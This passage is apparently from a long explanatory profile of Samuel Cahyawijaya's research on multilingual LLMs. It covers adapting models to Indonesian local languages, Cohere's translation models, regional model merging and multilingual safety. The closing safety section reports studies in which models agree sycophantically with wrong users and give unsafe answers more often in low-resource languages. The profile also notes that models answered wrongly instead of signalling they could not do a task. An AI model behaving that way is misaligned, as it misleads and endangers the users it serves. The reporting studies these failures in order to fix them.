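| with InstructAlign | 30.6 | 63.8 |
| BLOOMZ, 1.1 billion parameters | 28.4 | 65.5 |
| with one-language training | 31.4 | 65.1 |
| with InstructAlign | 32.5 | 66.3 |
| BLOOMZ, 3 billion parameters | 30.9 | 69.1 |

With InstructAlign, the 1.1-billion-parameter model did better in the new languages than an unadapted model almost three times its size. Most of the gain came from training on those languages at all, and pairing them with English or Indonesian added only about one point. Replay mattered more for the old languages. Without it, the smaller model's average in English and Indonesian fell from 61.2 to 54.1.

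Some results were worse than the averages suggest. The larger adapted model lost almost five points on one Indonesian sentiment test while gaining six in English. The scores in the new languages are low partly because every model scored only about 3–6% at recognising emotions and topics. On NusaX's sentiment task, the smaller model rose from 31 to 46 in Acehnese but only from 28 to 36 in Buginese, which is hardly better than guessing among three labels.

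Even this much training is costly for a very large model. In-context learning avoids it by putting examples inside the prompt. In one demonstration, several LLMs received five words of an invented language, including *hamham* for "eat" and *balabala* for "ice cream", and could more or less translate a sentence made from them. In-context query alignment, which is also the subject of Cahyawijaya's paper with Lovenia and Fung, does something similar with whole sentences. A program searches a collection of translations for sentences similar to the user's text and puts them in front of it. For a Javanese review, the prompt might be:

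> "Panganane enak banget" means "The food is very good". "Aku ora seneng panggonan iki" means "I don't like this place". Text: "Panggonane resik lan panganane enak." Is the sentiment negative, neutral or positive?

The Javanese text means that the place is clean and the food is good. The prompt contains no labelled reviews, so the method works even without a sentiment dataset.

In tests with XGLM, a 7.5-billion-parameter model, query alignment raised the score in 56% of cases, by around 10 points, and lowered it in the rest, by around 5. An earlier method, which translates the labels instead of similar sentences, lowered the score in 88% of cases, by around 20 points.

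The gains were uneven. Without other examples in the prompt, query alignment helped in seven of nine African languages, raising Nigerian Pidgin from 57 to 73 on a news-topic task. It lowered scores in all six Indonesian local languages tested, including Sundanese, which fell from 64 to 57. In ten indigenous languages of the Americas, scores rose from 17–19 to 28–34, but mostly, it seems, because XGLM went from repeating one answer to guessing. The task had three possible answers. If they are equally common, a model that always gives the same one has an average F1 of 16.7% (50% for that label and zero for the others), while random guessing gets about 33%.

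Results were better with Aya-101, where query alignment raised accuracy on the figure-of-speech test by about 8 points in Javanese and 4 in Sundanese. Cahyawijaya nevertheless recommends translating the text into English first if a good translation system exists, and using query alignment when there is neither such a system nor labelled data for the task. This advice is sensible given the mixed results, but query alignment still requires a collection of translations, which many of Indonesia's languages also lack.

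### Newer models

GPT-3.5 Turbo and BLOOMZ are long out of date, so the thesis's individual scores are a poor guide to current models, but the gap between languages has persisted. Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Lost in the Tower of Babel*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three other models, mostly in 203 languages. GPT-5.4 translated best, averaging 45.5 into English and 35.4 out of it on chrF++, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Scores for different target languages aren't strictly comparable, but the higher score into English matches what Bang and colleagues saw with Sundanese.

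When asked to write longer texts, the five models kept to the requested language about equally well in most languages, but differed clearly in those with the fewest resources. They were allowed to refuse, but on most tasks they attempted more than 94% of requests, and wrong answers were much more common than refusals. Speakers of small languages therefore get little warning when a model can't handle a task. Some of the errors may come from the prompts, which Mukherjee and colleagues produced with machine translation.

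Models show a similar divide in grammar. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, gave open-weight models pairs of sentences in 101 languages that differed in one word form, such as a verb that did or didn't agree with its subject. A model passed if it gave the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would get 50% right. The largest model in each of six families got 92–99% right in the best-resourced languages and about 61–69% in the least-resourced. The lowest group includes ancient languages such as Gothic, so its results are a poor guide to how models handle living languages with millions of speakers. The test is also poorly suited to Indonesian, whose verbs don't agree with their subjects in person or number.

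The newer evidence for Acehnese and Buginese is indirect because Mukherjee and colleagues mainly report averages for groups of languages with similar resources. Their 203 languages come from the same family of translated texts that supplied InstructAlign's Acehnese and Buginese sentences. The averages make it likely that both languages still lag behind Indonesian, but they don't show how much of the gap reported in the thesis remains.

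## Work since joining Cohere: translation, regional adaptation and safety

Cahyawijaya's thesis was about efficient ways to add languages to existing models. At Cohere, Cahyawijaya joined teams with enough computing power to train large models, and worked on two translation models, Command A Translate (2025) and North Small Translate (September 2026). Tom Kocmi led both papers, which have 17 and 23 authors, listed almost entirely alphabetically after Kocmi. Cahyawijaya is not an author of Tiny Aya, a multilingual model family tested on Indonesian moral dilemmas in *Pancasila-Dilemmas* (2026).

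### Translation

A good translation model learns little from most text because it already translates it well. After a first round of instruction tuning, North Small Translate could translate more than 90% of its training documents without a major error, according to Kocmi and colleagues. The team looked for the rest with difficulty filtering, a method it had developed for Command A Translate. An early version of the model translates each document into a randomly chosen language with plenty of data, and a judge model checks the translation for errors. If a human translation exists, the team keeps the document only when the model's version is worse. If none exists, the team drops the document when the model's translation has hardly any errors. One weakness is that the filter could discard a text that the model translates well into German but badly into Tamil.

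The team also turned the model's own mistakes into training data. The model drafted a translation, a second model marked the errors and a third corrected them, for up to ten rounds. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training method that uses pairs of better and worse answers, then raised the probability of the corrected version relative to the draft. This increased the model's average score across 14 languages from 76.2 to 80.1 on the previous year's test.

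The next step was reinforcement learning, in which the model produces translations and a judge's scores serve as rewards. Some scores improved, especially for faithfulness to the source, but the average fell to 80.0 because translations got worse in a few languages with little data. Kocmi and colleagues attribute this to the judge's weakness in those languages. A final, light round of DPO aimed at the problem languages and skills raised the average to 81.8. The same problem would probably arise with most local languages of Indonesia, since a judge can't reward good translations into Buginese, for example, if it can't recognise them.

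The main test used the 2026 texts from WMT, an annual translation competition, which released them after the team had finished the model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored fluency and accuracy from 0 to 100. The comparison covered two commercial services and open-weight models with under a trillion parameters. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | All languages | Europe | Middle East and Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
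| North Small Translate, correcting its own drafts | 84.4 | 82.5 | 87.2 |
| North Small Translate | 83.6 | 82.0 | 86.1 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 81.6 | 80.3 | 83.5 |
| DeepL NextGen | 81.4 | 82.3 | 80.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 79.5 | 73.5 | 88.4 |
| Command A+ | 76.5 | 76.0 | 77.4 |
| Command A Translate | 70.0 | 68.8 | 71.7 |
| Google Translate | 68.2 | 68.0 | 68.4 |

North Small Translate and Command A+, Cohere's general model, share the same foundation, so the seven-point gap between them comes mostly from the translation training. The larger gap between North Small Translate and Command A Translate also reflects the newer foundation. Google's much smaller Gemma 4 did better than either version of North Small Translate on languages from Asia and the Middle East.

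The lead also depends on the test. On an older test, which the team scored with a program called xCOMET, North Small Translate got 80.6, slightly behind DeepL (81.8), Command A+ (81.0) and Google Translate (80.8). Kocmi and colleagues argue that leading systems have nearly solved that test and that LLM judges are more reliable than xCOMET. They compared both with human ratings of 24,000 translated passages in ten languages. An LLM judge did better than xCOMET but still not very well, agreeing with people about pairs of translations in about 51% of cases, compared with 45% for xCOMET.

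North Small Translate's 50 languages include Indonesian, Malay, Filipino, Thai and Vietnamese, but not Javanese, Sundanese or any other local language of Indonesia. The 14 languages the team added after the initial training are all European. Two of them, Icelandic and Maltese, have well under a million speakers each, far fewer than Javanese. Official status probably matters more than number of speakers, because governments pay for translations of small national languages and competitions include them.

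### Adapting a model to Southeast Asia

North Small Translate's first round of tuning produced four separate models, which the team combined by model merging, or averaging their parameters with chosen weights. *Anthropogenic Regional Adaptation*, a 2026 SEACrowd paper with Cahyawijaya as the first of three main contributors, instead used merging to try to make image-and-text models better at Southeast Asian content without making them worse at content from the rest of the world.

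Cahyawijaya and colleagues express this aim as a single score to maximise:

(1 − α) Q_regional + α Q_global,

where the two Qs are a model's scores on regional and worldwide tests, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the worldwide score counts. They took α = 0.43 from an index of globalisation, using the part that measures contact between people across borders.

Their method has two stages. First, they train a copy of an existing model on regional data. For Gemma-3, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, this included images from SEA-VL, the collection described earlier, and English instructions machine-translated into languages such as Indonesian, Thai, Khmer and Lao. A filter kept only examples from the region that a reward model, which scores quality, rated highly enough. Second, they merge the regional copy with the original:

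θ_merged = β θ_regional + (1 − β) θ_original.

Here θ stands for all of a model's parameters and β is the weight on the regional copy. With β = 0.1, a parameter that is 0.50 in the original and 0.70 in the copy becomes 0.1 × 0.70 + 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.52. The team tried several weights and compared the results on questions about pictures.

| Weight on the regional copy | Southeast Asian average | SEAVQA alone | Global average |
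|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (original Gemma-3) | 56.3 | 41.0 | 63.5 |
| 5% | 63.7 | 61.2 | 64.3 |
| 10% | 63.8 | 61.7 | 64.4 |
| 50% | 57.8 | 59.5 | 56.7 |
| 70% | 56.0 | 54.0 | 56.3 |
| 100% (unmerged copy) | 42.2 | 41.9 | 42.1 |

The original's combined score is 0.57 × 56.3 + 0.43 × 63.5 = 59.4. With a 10% weight it rises to 0.57 × 63.8 + 0.43 × 64.4 = 64.1. The 10% model ranks first whatever the choice of α, because it has the highest average in both columns.

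Nearly all of the regional gain comes from SEAVQA, a benchmark of questions about Southeast Asian culture. Its score rose by 20.7 points, which accounts for 6.9 of the 7.5 points gained in the three-benchmark regional average. Scores rose only from 60.1 to 60.2 on the Southeast Asian part of *WorldCuisines*, and from 67.8 to 69.5 on the Southeast Asian part of CVQA, a benchmark of questions about pictures from many cultures.

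It is also odd that the unmerged copy did hardly better on SEAVQA than the original, while mixing in just 5% of it added 20 points. Training may have taught the copy about the region but damaged skills it needed to answer, which merging then restored; the team's own explanation is similar. Another possibility is that merging mostly helped the model give answers in the form that SEAVQA expects. The form of the training questions mattered in a separate experiment, where the copy's regional score was 41.9 after training on open-ended questions and 21.6 after training on multiple-choice ones.

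Native speakers also rated answers in five national languages, with higher scores being better. The 10% model beat the original in Filipino, Thai, Vietnamese and Malay, but showed no sign of improvement in Indonesian, the region's largest language, where it scored slightly lower (2.07 against 2.15). The unmerged copy did best in Indonesian, at 2.29, and its regional average of 2.23 was about the same as the merged model's 2.22. People in the region therefore found its answers better than its collapse on the benchmarks would suggest. But on questions from outside the region it scored only 1.18, against 2.54 for the original and 2.42 for the merged model.

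For these human ratings, the choice of α does matter. The merged model gained 0.13 points regionally and lost 0.12 globally, so it scores higher overall only if α is below about 0.52. Cahyawijaya and colleagues present the globalisation index as an objective way to set α. But people's contact with foreigners doesn't determine how much worldwide knowledge they would give up for a model that knows their own region better. Researchers could ask them about that trade-off directly.

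The method also worked, to a lesser extent, on an image generator and a model that matches images with text. For the image generator, a 25% weight on the regional copy raised the human score for correctness from 1.49 to 1.57, while the unmerged regional copy scored 1.43. For the matching model, the best weight was 75%. The right weight evidently varies a lot, so anyone using the method needs good regional tests to find it, and the smaller languages lack them. Cahyawijaya and colleagues acknowledge that Khmer and Lao had far less data and testing than Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese.

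### Safety in many languages

A model that can name a Balinese dish may still give a harmful answer in Balinese. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025) explains why models tend to be less safe in languages other than English. Cahyawijaya is one of its 16 authors, all from Cohere or its research arm, Cohere Labs, and the paper gives their joint view.

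Developers do most of their safety training and testing in English, and their lists of harms reflect Western concerns. Translating the tests only partly helps, because a harmful request can lose its meaning in translation and some harms are specific to one place. The gap also tends to widen, because developers increasingly use existing models to write training data and judge answers, and those models are worst in the languages that most need help. Volunteers can't always fill the gap. Cohere Labs' Aya project, which gathered instruction data in many languages, began with 35 volunteers for Burmese, but their contributions stopped suddenly when civil war broke out in Myanmar.

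The paper is mainly a review of earlier studies. A 2024 study by Lingfeng Shen and colleagues, for example, found that GPT-4 gave more harmful and more irrelevant answers in languages with few resources. Peppin and colleagues also describe how the Aya team made its own model safer by training it on a teacher model's safe replies to harmful requests. This cut harmful answers by 78–89%, as judged by human experts, which suggests that developers can considerably narrow the gap between languages by including more of them in safety training.

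An earlier paper, *Cendol* (2024), which Cahyawijaya led while at HKUST, had reached a more hopeful conclusion about safety training in English alone. The team built the Cendol models, which have 300 million to 13 billion parameters, from Google's mT5 and Meta's LLaMA-2 model families, using about 50 million prompts, many from NusaCrowd's datasets. The best Cendol model outscored other models of comparable size by about 20 points on language-understanding tasks, but it did much less well on local knowledge. On a set of Indonesian school exam questions, the Cendol models mostly ranked at the bottom.

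Cendol's results are also useful to groups with small budgets. For the two largest models, the team used LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small set of added parameters. A 13-billion-parameter model tuned this way scored 47.5 on understanding, while a fully tuned one with 3.7 billion parameters scored 59.8. Replacing the model's vocabulary with an Indonesian one cut the number of tokens per text by 21% and made answers about 19% faster. Researchers still build on the smaller models. *Lius* (2026) adapts three of them to Kupang Malay, a language of western Timor, and includes 1,000 of Cendol's original examples in the training to limit forgetting.

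On a toxicity test in Indonesian, where higher scores are safer, the LLaMA-2 versions of Cendol scored 25–29% and the mT5 versions 2–7%. Meta had trained LLaMA-2 mostly on English text and with safety measures that mT5 lacked. The Cendol team concluded that safety learned in English carries over to Indonesian.

This evidence is weak because LLaMA-2 and mT5 differ in many ways besides safety. If Meta's safety work explained the scores, LLaMA-2 Chat, the version with the most safety training, should have done especially well. It scored 20–21%, below both Cendol versions and below SEA-LION, a Southeast Asian model from another developer, which scored 28%. The order was reversed on a test of truthfulness, where the LLaMA-2 versions scored 31% and 72% and four of the five mT5 versions scored 88% or more. The tests were also machine-translated from English, a limitation the team acknowledges, and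 the safety results covered Indonesian but none of the local languages.

Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) criticised Cendol on similar grounds in *IndoSafety*. Cendol's safety training used only 187 examples, and its tests ignored Indonesian sensitivities such as religion, ethnic stereotypes and separatism. They wrote a new test in formal and colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau, but left Cendol out because it handled the prompts too poorly to be evaluated.

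Sahabat-AI, another Indonesian model, gave unsafe answers to 14% of the prompts in formal Indonesian, 27% in Javanese and 35% in Sundanese. GPT-4o's rates varied less across these three languages, at 9%, 11% and 12%, but its rate reached 19% in Minangkabau. GPT-4o also judged all the answers, including its own, so small differences between models mean little.

The same researchers then gave one model safety training in formal Indonesian only. Out of 500 prompts per language, its unsafe answers fell from 201 to 35 in Indonesian, from 196 to 45 in Javanese and from 178 to 45 in Sundanese. This is much better evidence of transfer than Cendol's because it compares the same model before and after training. But it shows transfer between related languages spoken in the same country, which is easier than transfer from English. The training used LoRA, so the method that worked badly for teaching languages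 to Cendol can be good enough for teaching safety.

Newer evidence suggests that safety training in English carries over only partly to other languages. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested six models in 38 languages for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Each prompt came with two prewritten replies, one agreeing and one disagreeing or declining. They counted a model as sycophantic if it gave the tokens of the agreeing reply a higher average log-probability.

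Aya Expanse, a Cohere Labs model, preferred to agree in 37% of cases in well-resourced languages, 47% in those with fewer resources, and 55% in five languages nearly absent from instruction tuning, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese. For Gemma 3, the rates in the same three groups were 26%, 27% and 39%. The models were no less likely to agree when the topic was dangerous. Shah and colleagues conclude that training coverage matters more than model size, although they tested only models with 7 to 24 billion parameters.

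Some of the increase may reflect poor understanding rather than a tendency to agree with the user. A model that couldn't understand the prompt at all might choose each reply about half the time, and most of the averages in the lowest group are moving towards 50%. But poor understanding can't explain the whole increase, because several models agreed more than 70% of the time on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao. Either way, the safety training has failed to protect the user.

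In *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide*, Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026) review several of their own studies and likewise find that safety training and factual corrections in English often don't carry over to underrepresented languages. Overall, the evidence supports Peppin and colleagues more than the broad claim in the Cendol paper. Some safety does carry over, especially between related languages, but developers can't assume it has without testing each language.

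Peppin and colleagues ask governments to pay for open safety tests, both translated and locally written, and for long-term data work in endangered languages. They also want public support for multilingual research, including computing power, and pressure on companies to disclose which languages their models support and how well they perform in each. Cohere sells multilingual models and could gain from such funding, but the disclosure proposal would apply to it too. Cahyawijaya also coauthored a 2025 paper on keyword bias, the tendency of safety filters to react to particular words instead of the meaning of a request.

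Some of these ideas have since become common in the industry. In February 2026, the signatories of the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments recognised the need for tests in underrepresented languages, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief on the most dangerous uses of AI from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum accepts that safety can be worse outside English, but says it is unclear whether the models or the filters around them cause the problem. It also describes an international exercise, led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, in which automated judges differed substantially from human experts in several of the ten languages tested. The Forum recommends checking such judges separately in each language, which for Javanese or Buginese means finding native speakers before relying on automated safety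 scores.
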